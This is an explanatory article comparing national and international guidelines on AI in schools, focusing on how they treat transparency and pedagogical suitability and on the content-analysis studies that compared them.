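# Transparency and pedagogical suitability in guidelines on AI for schools: how national and international documents compare

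## Guidelines on AI in schools: who issues them and what they are for

Guidelines on AI in schools are usually non-binding recommendations from public or international bodies on how teachers, pupils and administrators should use artificial intelligence. An early example is the *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education*, which ministers and other delegates adopted in 2019 at a conference of UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency. The European Commission, national ministries in countries such as Denmark and the Philippines, and most US state education departments have since issued their own.

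Schools already had AI programs that adapt exercises to a pupil's level, mark short answers or flag pupils who may drop out when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. That release made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) available to any child with a phone. Most of the guidelines date from after the release, and several cover only generative AI.

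Transparency and pedagogical suitability are two principles that recur in these guidelines. Transparency means that people affected by an AI system should know that a school uses it, how it works and what it does with their data. Pedagogical suitability means that a tool should serve a teaching aim, fit the learner's age and needs, and be supported by evidence. Few people object to either principle in the abstract, but what schools must do to follow them is much less settled. That depends first on which document applies to a school and how binding it is.

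### What counts as basic education

The guidelines mostly concern basic education, a term that covers different ages in different places. The International Standard Classification of Education, which UNESCO maintains so that countries can compare school statistics, defines it as primary plus lower secondary school, ending at about age 15 or 16. AGROVOC, the thesaurus of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses the same definition.

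Under Brazil's national education law (Senado Federal, *LDB*), compulsory basic education runs from preschool at age 4 through upper secondary school to age 17. China also counts upper secondary school as basic education. Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025) describes a programme for primary, junior high and senior high schools. North Americans mostly say "K-12" instead, meaning kindergarten to grade 12, or roughly ages 5 to 18.

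A broad definition of "school", from preschool to the end of secondary school, works best for comparing guidelines. A narrower one would leave out 16- and 17-year-olds, who probably use chatbots most freely. But not all the documents cover that whole range. According to Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025), a notice from the EU's network on national education systems, the Danish recommendations apply to primary and lower secondary school. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) goes up to grade 12. Brazil's new rules also cover universities. So when one country looks stricter than another, it helps to check first whether their guidelines cover children of the same age.

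### Kinds of document

International guidance is the least binding kind. The delegates in Beijing, among them 50 ministers and vice ministers, recommended that governments "consider implementing" a list of actions in accordance with their own laws, policies and practices, which does not oblige them to act. The European Commission wrote its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) for teachers and school leaders rather than governments, but they explicitly state that they are non-binding.

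National guidance comes from ministries or agencies with some authority over the schools they address, but they vary a lot in how much of that authority they use. Lithuania's Ministry of Education, Science and Sport wrote guidelines to help each school draw up its own AI rules, but said that no school has to do so (*Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed*, 2026). The Northern Ireland Department of Education's *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is firmer. Its stated purpose is to encourage the use of generative AI in a "safe, secure and supportive manner", but schools are also to follow enhanced disciplinary and safeguarding procedures in cases of misuse, and to identify who is responsible for managing the risk of errors when people rely too much on the software.

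In federal countries, states or provinces issue the guidelines. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers documents from 35 US states and Puerto Rico, which range from 2 pages in Hawaii to 408 in Illinois. Some states add a model policy, whose wording a school district can adopt as its own. Districts may also have their own policies under the state's guidance, and schools may have their own rules under the district's policy.

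Unlike guidelines, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) is legally binding and can be enforced. It places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on the organisations that use them, including schools. It classes AI used for admissions, grading or monitoring pupils' behaviour as high-risk, which brings extra duties, and bans a few practices outright. The Commission summarises the Act in its own non-binding guidelines.

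Technical standards are specifications precise enough for an engineer to test a product against. Few teachers read them, but they matter when a government or buyer requires suppliers to meet one, even if the school doesn't know it exists.

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Brazil's *diretrizes* ("guidelines") are binding. The National Education Council approved them on 1 September 2026, with prohibitions that apply immediately and 12 months for schools to adapt to the rest, according to the private schools' confederation Confenen (2026). The council's opinions have no effect until the education minister confirms them (Conselho Nacional de Educação, 2025), and the minister confirmed the guidelines on 10 November, according to Agência Gov's *Governo do Brasil estabelece diretrizes para uso responsável da IA na educação* (2026). The United Arab Emirates published a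 "manual", but its ministry warned that use outside the approved frameworks would bring accountability under existing school regulations, according to Gulf News' *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools*.

Binding guidelines can also leave important matters open. The Philippine Department of Education issued its "Foundational Guidelines" as a departmental order, saying that AI adoption had outpaced enforceable policies. Sueno (2026) argues in *DepEd OKs classroom AI, now we must build the safety control* that the order still leaves schools and teachers to manage the hardest risk, generative AI's effect on how pupils come to know things.

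### Soft law, or why schools follow advice

Soft law means rules that are not legally binding but that organisations tend to follow as if they were. Memon and colleagues describe how this happens in the United States. A federal or state agency that wants a binding rule normally has to publish a draft and take public comments. An agency issuing guidance can skip most of that procedure, so it can act quickly and revise the guidance when the technology changes. Nobody can directly enforce guidance, but organisations often comply anyway because they expect enforcement to come and would rather adjust early.

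Districts that treat voluntary guidelines as rules are sometimes right to do so. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for making websites usable by disabled people, began as voluntary. The US Department of Justice later made them binding under the Americans with Disabilities Act for state and local governments, including public schools. Any district that had already followed them had fewer changes to make to its websites.

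Non-binding guidance probably has influence for reasons besides anticipation. Danish law makes each school's board responsible for approving teaching resources. The board does not have to follow the national agency's seven recommendations on generative AI, but parents and staff who must soon decide about a chatbot may have little else to guide them. A head teacher who followed the ministry's advice can cite it if a parent complains. Guidance also spreads through policy diffusion, in which one body's documents adopt ideas and wording from another's. Some US states, for example, reproduced model text from the non-profit TeachAI almost word for word.

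It is harder to say how strongly any of this works for AI in classrooms. Memon and colleagues cite 2026 surveys by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which 59% of American teachers and other educators reported using AI for their work, but only 18% said school administrators had given them formal guidance. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers that year, 70% used AI tools for schoolwork and 35% did not understand their school's rules on it. These are self-reports from one country. Still, more than half the states had published guidance by then, and it can't work as soft law if teachers never receive it.

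### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: delegates from more than 100 countries adopted the Beijing Consensus. GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education, calls it the first document of its kind.
- 2021: UNESCO followed it with a guide for policy-makers.
- 2022: the European Commission published the first edition of its ethical guidelines for educators, ahead of the surge in generative AI.
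- July 2023: Australia produced a draft national framework for schools with 22 principles, which the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor's *The State of AI and Education Policy Internationally* lists in its survey for New Zealand.
- August and September 2023: Oregon, then California, issued the first US state guidance. Another 33 states and Puerto Rico had joined them by the end of August 2026.
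- May 2025: a steering committee of the Chinese Ministry of Education released its guide, with separate limits for primary, middle and high school.
- November 2025: Eurydice reported Denmark's seven recommendations. A practical guide to lawful use came out in January 2026, as Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, noted.
- February 2026: the United Arab Emirates barred pupils under 13 from generative AI, in a manual that Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026) covered on the 14th.
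- 20 February 2026: the Philippines issued its first comprehensive national guideline on AI in basic education.
- 5 March 2026: the European Commission launched its revised guidelines, a date given in ETUCE's *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines*, a notice from the European teachers' union federation.
- June 2026: Norway announced guidance that mostly keeps generative AI out of grades 1 to 7, according to Digital Watch's *Norway restricts generative AI use in primary schools*.
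- 1 September 2026: Russian schools began to offer an AI specialisation within advanced computer science, which www1.ru's *Neural Networks in Textbooks* (2026) had reported in May.
- 10 November 2026: Brazil's education minister confirmed the council's rules.

Unlike the other documents, the Russian one is a curriculum. It sets out what pupils learn about AI but not how a school should use AI to teach other subjects, such as history. Governments often announce AI curricula and guidelines on teaching with AI together, and the two are easy to confuse. The Commission distinguishes between learning about AI and learning with AI, and concentrates on the second.

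The listed guidelines have also become more specific over time. The 2019 text consists of general wishes for governments. By 2026, several ministries were telling schools which children may use which tools, and two had attached consequences.

### The two principles in a classroom

Suppose a seven-year-old reads a passage aloud to a tablet, an app scores her 41 out of 100, and the school moves her to a lower reading group because of the score. Her parents ask what she got wrong, but the teacher can't tell them because the app shows only the score. She may have stumbled over the words, the room may have been noisy, or the software may have been trained on recordings of children with a different accent.

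Under the principle of transparency, the parents would have known beforehand that software scores reading and what happens to the recording. It is harder to explain why the software gave a score of 41. The part of transparency that concerns why a system gave a particular output is called explainability. The delegates in Beijing wanted AI design to be "transparent and auditable". Auditable means that an outside expert could check whether the app marks some accents down, even if no parent could follow the details. Transparency also includes disclosure of AI use, which means a pupil or teacher stating that AI helped to make a piece of work.

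Suppose a ten-year-old types eight fraction problems from his homework into a chatbot, which returns correct answers with working, and he copies them out. Nothing is hidden from him, since he knows he is using AI and can see the steps. The chatbot has also done what its makers built it to do. But he hasn't practised adding fractions, which was the purpose of the homework.

That is a failure of pedagogical suitability, and full transparency would not have prevented it. Conversely, the reading app might turn out to be an excellent teaching aid that nobody can explain. Denmark's agency advises schools to use generative AI only when it suits educational purposes. The Commission observes that developers of purpose-built educational software did much of the work of judging suitability before the product reached a school, whereas with general-purpose chatbots this task is shifting to teachers.

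### Why schools are a special case

General codes of AI ethics tend to assume an adult who can read a notice, consider it and decline to use the system. A six-year-old cannot do any of these things, and telling her that an algorithm is processing her data means almost nothing to her. This is one reason why the Danish agency asks schools to inform parents about their approach. The software may be collecting her mouse clicks, key presses and time spent on each page. The Commission warns that commercial suppliers can end up with more access to such data, and more control over it, than the school.

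Older pupils could read the notice, but they can't refuse either, because attendance is compulsory. Some language-learning apps use emotion recognition, which infers how a learner feels from their face or voice. A teenager may use such an app on her own outside school, but under the AI Act that use of emotion recognition becomes illegal once her school requires the app. The difference is that she can no longer refuse. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but none for a pupil's age.

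Teachers assign essays to make pupils think, so a sound essay is of little use to them if a chatbot did the thinking. An employer, by contrast, may not care how a sound report was produced. The Norwegian government bases its near-ban on this concern about learning. *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools* (Jungco, 2026) reports Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre as saying that young children who use AI are at greater risk of skipping important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics.

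## How international guidelines have been compared, and what the comparisons found

Each body writes its guidelines separately. To find out whether they agree, researchers mostly use content analysis, in which they sort passages of the documents into defined categories and compare the results. A codebook lists the categories with their definitions or keywords, and a code is the label attached to a passage.

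In a typical content analysis, researchers find the documents, decide which ones to include, choose a codebook, sort the passages, and add or merge categories when passages don't fit. Choices at every step affect the result, and teams that studied guidelines on AI in education chose differently and ended up with different lists of principles. All the lists include transparency, but only one has a separate principle for pedagogical suitability.

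### Eleven principles from 84 documents

School researchers borrowed their codebook from general AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether companies, governments and research institutes were converging on one idea of ethical AI. No database indexes such documents, so they started from four web pages that listed AI guidelines, which yielded 27 usable documents. Google searches for phrases like "AI principles" and "ethical AI" added 28, and the references in all these documents added 17. They continued searching until 23 April 2019 and found 12 more, for a total of 84.

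To be included, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which probably affected where the documents came from. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced one of its own.

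One researcher read the documents and, without a preset codebook, labelled every relevant passage in whatever terms fitted it, a method social scientists call inductive coding. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these codes into 13 categories, with help from the philosophical literature, and merged two of the categories into others with similar meanings. They put "explainability", "disclosure" and "communication", for example, under transparency.

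That left eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The others were beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

Jobin and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why transparency was the most common principle. Some philosophers regard it as a condition that makes ethical principles workable, rather than as a principle in its own right. A mother who doesn't know that software graded her son's essay can't ask whether the software graded it fairly. Someone who cares mainly about fairness, privacy or responsibility therefore has a reason to include transparency too.

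### Four new principles for schools

Guidance for schools came later, and at first there was little of it. Adams and Lemermeyer (2021), in *AI & Education Scoping Project*, a report for the Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada, looked for ethical guidance on AI that concerned children and schooling from kindergarten to grade 12. They found five documents, all from 2019 or later. One was a research report that the Australian government commissioned. The World Economic Forum's document came out of a single workshop, and the Beijing Consensus came out of a single conference. The guidance from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, was still a draft. The Institute for Ethical AI in Education, at the University of Buckingham in England, finished its framework only in 2021, after a consultation.

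With their colleagues Patti Pente and Geoffrey Rockwell, they looked for each of Jobin's eleven principles in the school documents. This is deductive coding, because the categories are set before the reading starts. They found seven of the eleven, all but trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. They also adapted some of the seven for children. Under freedom and autonomy, for instance, they added the keyword "assent", the agreement of a child too young to give legal consent.

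Some passages fitted none of the seven well, and the team added four principles for them:

- pedagogical appropriateness, which this text calls pedagogical suitability
- children's rights
- AI literacy, or knowing enough about AI to use it and question it
- teacher well-being, which includes workload

Seven and four also make eleven, so it is easy to mistake their list for Jobin's.

For transparency, they kept Jobin's eight keywords (transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing) and added "age-appropriate language". For pedagogical appropriateness, they chose "evidence-based", "educational research-based", "developmentally appropriate", "child-centred AI", "alignment with learner needs" and "appropriate use". Their table lists the headings or themes in each document that they counted towards each principle.

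| Document | Counted towards transparency | Counted towards pedagogical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Australian research report (2019) | "Transparency; Explainability" | "Learning with AI" |
| World Economic Forum (2019) | "Ensuring algorithmic accountability" | "Algorithms for Children; Assessment and Evaluation" |
| Beijing Consensus (2019) | "Ensuring ethical, transparent and auditable use of education data and algorithms" | "AI for learning and learning assessment; Monitoring, evaluation and research" |
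| UNICEF draft (2020) | "Provide transparency, explainability, and accountability for children" | "Create an enabling environment for child-centred AI" |
| Institute for Ethical AI in Education (2021) | "Transparency and Accountability" | "Achieving Educational Goals; Forms of Assessment" |

Every cell has an entry, but agreement on the two principles is weaker than that suggests. In the right-hand column, only UNICEF's entry contains one of the six keywords, and a heading about an "enabling environment" seems to concern what governments do around AI more than whether a given tool suits a given lesson. Teacher well-being has even less support, with separate entries only from the Beijing Consensus and the Institute's framework.

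The Alberta group also discussed real classrooms, and these discussions show its concerns more clearly than the keywords do. In one case, a grade 7 boy who was learning English asked his teacher how to spell "professional". Before she could get him to sound it out, he said the word to his laptop and Google's Read&Write software spelled it correctly, so he missed the practice. In another, a Chinese school used cameras and brain-wave sensors to measure pupils' concentration and sent the results to teachers and parents. The group ended that meeting by asking whether this was pedagogically appropriate. Its final list of open policy questions includes how to assess pedagogical appropriateness, for which it had found no test in the documents.

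Adams, Pente and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in K-12 education*, report the same seven principles and the same four additions, but from four documents instead of five. They describe these four documents as "globally relevant", so they probably dropped the Australian report, the only one of the original five with a national scope. Dropping it does not change the list, because at least two other documents support each of the four new principles.

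### Sorting one sentence

UNICEF's requirement in the table, "Provide transparency, explainability, and accountability for children", fits two principles in the Alberta codebook. "Transparency" and "explainability" are keywords for transparency, and "accountability" is a keyword for responsibility. "Children" alone matches nothing, because the keyword for the children's rights principle is "children's or child rights". Adams and Lemermeyer also entered the requirement under transparency and responsibility.

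There's nothing wrong with that, since UNICEF did ask for both. But anyone who counts filled cells will count this one sentence twice.

Other passages are harder to place. The Institute's "Achieving Educational Goals" also appears under two principles, beneficence and pedagogical appropriateness, although it contains no keyword for either. The researchers must have classified it by meaning, because reaching educational goals benefits children and is also the purpose of a teaching tool. They put the World Economic Forum's "Ensuring algorithmic accountability" under transparency, although it contains a keyword for responsibility. These decisions are defensible, but another coder could reasonably have made different ones, which is why some studies measure how often two coders agree.

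### Why another team found no pedagogical principle

Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in education*, asked whether a global consensus existed on the ethics of AI in education. They compared six documents: three from UNESCO (among them the Beijing Consensus), one from the European Commission, one from the European Parliament and one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They worked inductively, as Jobin had. They reread the texts, noted recurring words and definitions, turned these into 39 codes and grouped the codes into seven principles:

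- governance and stewardship
- transparency and accountability
- sustainability and proportionality
- privacy
- security and safety
- inclusiveness
- human-centred AI in education

None of these is about whether a tool suits the teaching.

The main reason is probably the choice of documents. Only the Beijing Consensus is in both sets. Half of Nguyen's documents are about AI in general: UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics, the Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI and the OECD's AI principles. People writing rules for hospitals and banks as well as schools have little reason to discuss whether software suits a ten-year-old. The Alberta team searched for documents about children and schools, while Nguyen and colleagues were interested in education at every level.

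The teams also classified similar material differently. Adams and Lemermeyer counted the Beijing Consensus heading on monitoring, evaluation and research under pedagogical appropriateness, presumably because evaluation shows whether a tool helps students learn. Nguyen and colleagues put their code for monitoring and evaluation under governance, and put "teacher role" and "learner agency" (learners' ability to make choices about their own learning) under human-centred AI. They also combined transparency and accountability into one principle, so they would have counted the UNICEF sentence once instead of twice.

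Nguyen's transparency principle holds that algorithms should be "explainable and justifiable for specific educational purposes". Being justifiable for an educational purpose is close to what Adams means by pedagogical appropriateness, so the absence of that principle from Nguyen's list does not show that the idea was absent from the documents.

A later scoping review, written after ChatGPT's release, covered nine international guidelines on AI in education and extracted 82 keywords and 12 principles. It treats nine of the principles as common to all nine guidelines. Six resemble entries on Nguyen's list: transparency, accountability, privacy, safety, sustainability, and a principle on diversity and equity that is close to inclusiveness. The review adds separate principles on democratic participation in planning, strengthening the position of teachers, and "empowerment of learners and learning".

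The remaining three (autonomy, ethical design and commercialisation) received less consistent emphasis. "Empowerment of learners and learning" comes closest to pedagogical suitability, but the two aren't the same. A chatbot that explains fractions may well empower a pupil studying at home, but the teacher may still have good reason to keep it out of a lesson on the same topic.

### What has changed in the documents since

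These studies are now mostly of historical interest. Adams's and Nguyen's teams compared ten different documents in total, all from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The Alberta group did anticipate some of what followed, and in June 2021 it spent a meeting on a writing tool that ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. UNICEF finished its guidance later that year. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI encouraged schools to redesign assessment rather than rely only on software that tries to detect AI-written work.

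There are now binding rules as well. The Alberta group concluded that classroom emotion monitoring rested on a false premise, because there was no good evidence that people or machines could read emotions accurately from faces. Its report to a teachers' association had no legal force, but the EU's AI Act now bans such monitoring in schools. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a legally binding treaty on AI for signature.

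*Governing AI in Education* (Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, February 2026) compared this newer generation of documents. It covered documents from UNESCO, the OECD, UNICEF, the Council of Europe, the EU, the World Bank and technical standards bodies, with a cut-off of September 2025. The codebook, fixed in advance, had ten dimensions, including transparency and accountability, data governance and child rights, assessment and academic integrity, teacher capacity, procurement (how schools buy software), and monitoring and evaluation.

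The comparisons found that the organisations broadly agree on safeguards. They agree that AI in education should be human-centred, transparent and accountable, and that it should respect rights and protect children's data. Across the documents, however, there is little practical support for poorer school systems, and there are few education-specific indicators, meaning measures that would show whether an AI system is good for pupils.

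Chumachenko and colleagues want agreed indicators for learning, equity and well-being, and standard ways to evaluate them. For an app that scores children's reading, one indicator might be how well its users read six months later compared with similar children who didn't have it. They worry that without such indicators and evaluation methods, technical standards will encourage "compliance minimalism". A school authority could set up every risk register that ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) calls for, pass the audit, and still not know whether the children are learning.

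The study's codebook has no category for pedagogical suitability, so the study cannot show whether the organisations agree on it. The missing indicators still matter for this principle, because it requires evidence and the organisations have not settled what to measure.

The study's cut-off date excludes the Commission's revised guidelines of March 2026. The study also did not cover national rules such as those of Norway and Brazil, which account for much of the recent disagreement, especially over age.

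### How much the agreement is worth

Unanimous agreement is more likely in a small set of documents. Transparency appeared in 73 (87%) of the 84 documents Jobin reviewed. In a random sample of five, it would appear in all five about half the time, and a reader might conclude that every guideline endorses it. The school studies compared sets of four, five, six and nine documents.

These comparisons did not use random samples. Hardly any guidance for schools existed in 2021, so five documents are enough to describe it if a team has found all of it. But the finding then covers only a handful of organisations, which is too few to call a "global consensus".

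The organisations are also not independent of one another. Nguyen's six documents all come from UNESCO, the EU or the OECD. The expert group behind the 2022 edition of the European Commission's *Ethical Guidelines on the use of AI* for teachers included representatives of UNICEF, UNESCO and the OECD. It built on the Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, which are among Nguyen's six. If the 2022 guidelines and UNESCO's contain the same principles, that may be because the same people worked on both. Even Jobin's much larger set counts separately three annual reports from one research institute, AI Now, and two versions of a single document from the engineers' association IEEE.

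The choice of codebook can also produce agreement. Adams's team searched for Jobin's eleven principles and found most of them, but might have reached a different result without a preset list. I don't think this invalidates the study, because the team failed to find four of the eleven and identified four principles that were not on Jobin's list.

The teams took some steps to address concerns about bias. Jobin and colleagues tested their search procedure before using it, had two researchers review the coding to reduce subjective judgement, and acknowledge that their set of documents may lean towards English. Nguyen and colleagues checked one another's coding, offer their principles as a starting point for debate, and suggest automated text analysis as a complement.

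Even with these precautions, counting mentions does not measure what a document requires. If one ministry writes that "AI use in schools should be transparent" and another writes that schools must tell parents, in writing and before first use, which software will grade their child's work, a coder gives each of them one mark for transparency. Yet the first statement requires almost nothing, while the second creates a duty, and parents could complain if a school failed to meet it.

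Jobin and colleagues give their counts in one table and spend most of the paper on how the same word covers different demands. Some of the bodies that call for transparency want disclosure of the source code, while others want disclosure of data use, the system's limitations, the evidence behind it or who is legally responsible. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to propose audits, while companies tend to propose technical fixes. The "trust" heading covers a guideline that warns against trusting AI too much as well as others that aim to increase trust. Jobin and colleagues conclude that the guidelines seem to converge when their principles are counted, but that the texts differ over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice.

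Later work on general AI ethics reached similar conclusions. Two of the three authors extended the analysis to 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found no principle common to all. The documents agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree" on the details of practice. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, also found meaningful differences between governments, companies and non-profit organisations where other studies had seen some consensus. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* accepts that the principles converge but repeats the criticism that principles alone do not settle practical problems.

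This objection applies more strongly to the school comparisons, because their main product is a list of principles. Nguyen and colleagues mark transparency as present in all six of their documents, but they also note that the Commission's 2019 guidelines extend it to the data, the system and the business model, whereas UNESCO's draft ties it to responsibility and accountability. Studies of state guidance have the same weakness when they code only whether a document addresses a topic, as Memon and colleagues do for many of their questions.

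Chumachenko and colleagues partly solve the problem by recording each document's legal force and filling their comparison tables with short descriptions instead of ticks. Ticks would have hidden the differences in their row for transparency and accountability. UNESCO wants disclosure of AI use in learning and assessment, while UNICEF wants children and their guardians to be informed. The AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems, largely from suppliers, and ISO/IEC 42001 calls for management controls inside an organisation. A school could have every pupil declare their use of chatbots, as UNESCO would like, and still not tell parents about the software that grades their children.

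A stricter codebook would record who has to act, what they have to do, who benefits and how an outsider could check. Recorded coverage of pedagogical appropriateness would fall the most. Its keywords include "evidence-based", which doesn't specify how much or what kind of evidence is needed, or who should collect it before a tool reaches a classroom.

*Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development* (Knight, 2025) reviewed 47 sets of ethics guidelines, with a focus on AI and education research. Where the guidelines discussed their evidence, it was mostly about the topic in general. Only 23% discussed evidence about the specific setting in which people would use the guideline, and 21% discussed evidence about the approaches they recommended for handling ethical problems.

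## How national and state guidelines have been compared, and what the comparisons found

Researchers who compare national and state guidelines also mostly use content analysis, but on many more documents. In the largest such comparison, published in November 2026, Memon and colleagues at the University of Washington analyzed 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 US states and Puerto Rico. They started from a list on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, checked official state websites for the latest versions, and kept only documents from state education departments. The set does not include Texas, Florida or New York, three of the four most populous states.

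### Two coders and a kappa of 0.73

Two of the researchers read three of the documents and turned the topics they found into 30 questions. Two questions cover the year and month of the latest version, and the other 28 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document mentions funding. Each researcher then independently answered all 30 questions for all 36 documents. They agreed on 932 of the 1,080 answers (86.3%).

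Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 0 means that they did no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Memon and colleagues report 0.73, which a common rule of thumb counts as "substantial". They don't give p_e, but it follows from the other two figures:

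p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.863 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.49

Guesswork would thus have got the coders to about 49%, and they covered 73% of the distance from there to full agreement.

This estimate of chance agreement is approximate, because the 86.3% covers all 30 questions and the kappa covers only the 28 yes-or-no ones. The 0.49 is probably a little low, since two coders who say yes equally often would agree by chance at least half the time. About 65% of the final answers are yes, which would put chance agreement at 0.65² + 0.35², or roughly 0.55. Agreement on the yes-or-no questions would then have been about 88%, and agreement on the dates noticeably worse, which fits the researchers' complaint that they sometimes couldn't work out when a state had published its guidance.

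A single kappa also doesn't show how well the coders agreed on each question. For example, 35 of the 36 documents address data privacy. If each coder had found one document that didn't, but not the same one, they would have agreed on 34 documents, or 94%. Two coders who say yes that often would agree 95% of the time by chance, so kappa for this question would be slightly below zero. For topics that nearly every document covers, it is better to look at the disputed passages than at kappa.

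As a further check, the researchers gave their codebook and a few worked examples to Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, and compared its answers with their own. Two people had already coded everything separately and discussed their disagreements. The model's answers differed from the agreed ones in 145 of 1,080 cases. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and changed their answer in 60, so at least one in 18 of the agreed answers had been wrong. The check could not catch mistakes that the model also made.

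### What the 36 documents cover

| Topic or audience | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy; academic integrity; algorithmic bias (each) | 35 | 97% |
| Training for teachers | 33 | 92% |
| Preparing pupils for work; personalised learning; equal access to AI (each) | 31 | 86% |
| Families, mentioned or given guidance; evaluating suppliers (each) | 30 | 83% |
| Redesigning lessons or assessment; pupils with disabilities (each) | 27 | 75% |
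| Deepfakes; pupils learning English (each) | 18 | 50% |
| Commitment to regular review | 17 | 47% |
| Rural or underserved districts | 15 | 42% |
| Guidance directly to IT staff | 12 | 33% |
| Guidance directly to pupils; AI companions (each) | 8 | 22% |
| Tribal or Indigenous communities | 5 | 14% |

Only one document, a three-page text from New Jersey, leaves out privacy, integrity and bias. Memon and colleagues link the topics that nearly all the documents cover to rules that schools already had. American schools must follow FERPA, the federal law on pupils' records, whether or not they use AI, and 29 of the 36 jurisdictions cite it. A state department can cover privacy by pointing to that law. Most departments had no older text to point to on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners, and the topic appears mainly in documents from 2026.

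Only eight documents contain guidance written for pupils, although nearly all cover what pupils may do. Most states leave teachers and school administrators to pass the rules on to pupils.

The researchers made 16 comparisons to test whether a state's guidance reflects its characteristics, such as income, school spending and party politics. Only one gave a clear result. In the five states whose guidance mentions tribal communities, Native Americans typically make up 10.3% of pupils, against 0.4% in the other states. States whose guidance mentions rural schools tend, if anything, to be less rural than the others (a median of 16.6% rural population against 28.1%), though that difference could easily be chance. With 36 documents, the tests can miss a real effect, especially when one group in a comparison is very small, as with teacher training, where one group had three documents.

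### Neither principle has a question of its own

None of the 30 questions covers transparency or pedagogical suitability as such. The study therefore does not report how many states expect schools to tell parents about grading software, or how many ask for evidence of learning before a school buys a tool.

The question that comes closest to transparency is whether a state disclosed that AI tools had helped to write its guidance, and 11 of the 36 did. That disclosure concerns only the department's own document, and a department could make it without asking schools to tell parents anything. The question on academic integrity includes source attribution, so a rule that pupils must declare their use of AI would count as a yes, but so would a single sentence against plagiarism.

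Evaluating suppliers could serve both principles if it covered how a product works and whether children learn from it, but many evaluations are narrower. *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026), a review for the consultancy The Learning Agency, describes a catalogue of vetted apps that Georgia's guidance links to. The vetting covers security and data privacy but not whether the apps improve learning. Digital Promise's *Evaluating AI in Education* (2026) sorted states' guidance on evaluating AI into three stages, from exploratory to systematic, and placed most states in the earliest. The 83% for supplier evaluation therefore can't be read as the share of states that want evidence.

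Personalised learning is an even weaker substitute for a measure of pedagogical suitability. A document earns a yes if it cites AI-adapted learning as a use for AI in schools. Kentucky's guidance, for example, recommends AI for "adaptive learning, and personalized education". Memon and colleagues object that the states name no software that does this and offer no evidence for it. Because a yes reflects a hope about what AI will do for pupils, a document could score well by expressing many such hopes without setting any test of suitability.

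The researchers drew their questions from the topics in the first three documents they read, and did not set out to study transparency and pedagogical suitability. The Alberta team, which compared school guidelines in 2021, had a category for pedagogical appropriateness and found relevant material in every document. The American texts do contain relevant duties. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, a template that several states have reused, requires teachers and pupils to disclose and explain any use of AI, expects suppliers to make clear when a user is dealing with an AI, and commits schools to using AI to help pupils reach educational goals. If a state adopted all of these provisions, the researchers' codebook would record the disclosure rule under academic integrity and would have no obvious category for the rest.

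### TeachAI and the spread of wording

TeachAI launched in May 2023 to advise governments on teaching with and about AI. Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, staffs and runs it. According to TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025), Code.org leads the initiative with Khan Academy, the World Economic Forum, the testing organisation ETS and the International Society for Technology in Education. TeachAI's *Steering Committee* page lists an advisory committee that includes UNICEF and the World Bank as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the publisher Pearson. By October 2024, 44 US state education agencies and 33 ministries and agencies elsewhere were taking part, according to TeachAI's *A Collaborative Initiative Shaping the Future of AI in Education* (2024).

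Policy diffusion usually leaves a trail of citations. Memon and colleagues found 328 distinct sources in the 36 documents. TeachAI appears in 28 documents (78%), almost as often as FERPA, and Code.org in 16 (44%). States also cite each other, 61 times in all, mostly early publishers such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. Most of these citations are just entries in a reference list. In eight cases a state openly took something over, as when Wisconsin presented material as "borrowed from" Washington. (Memon himself co-wrote Washington's guidance, and discloses it.)

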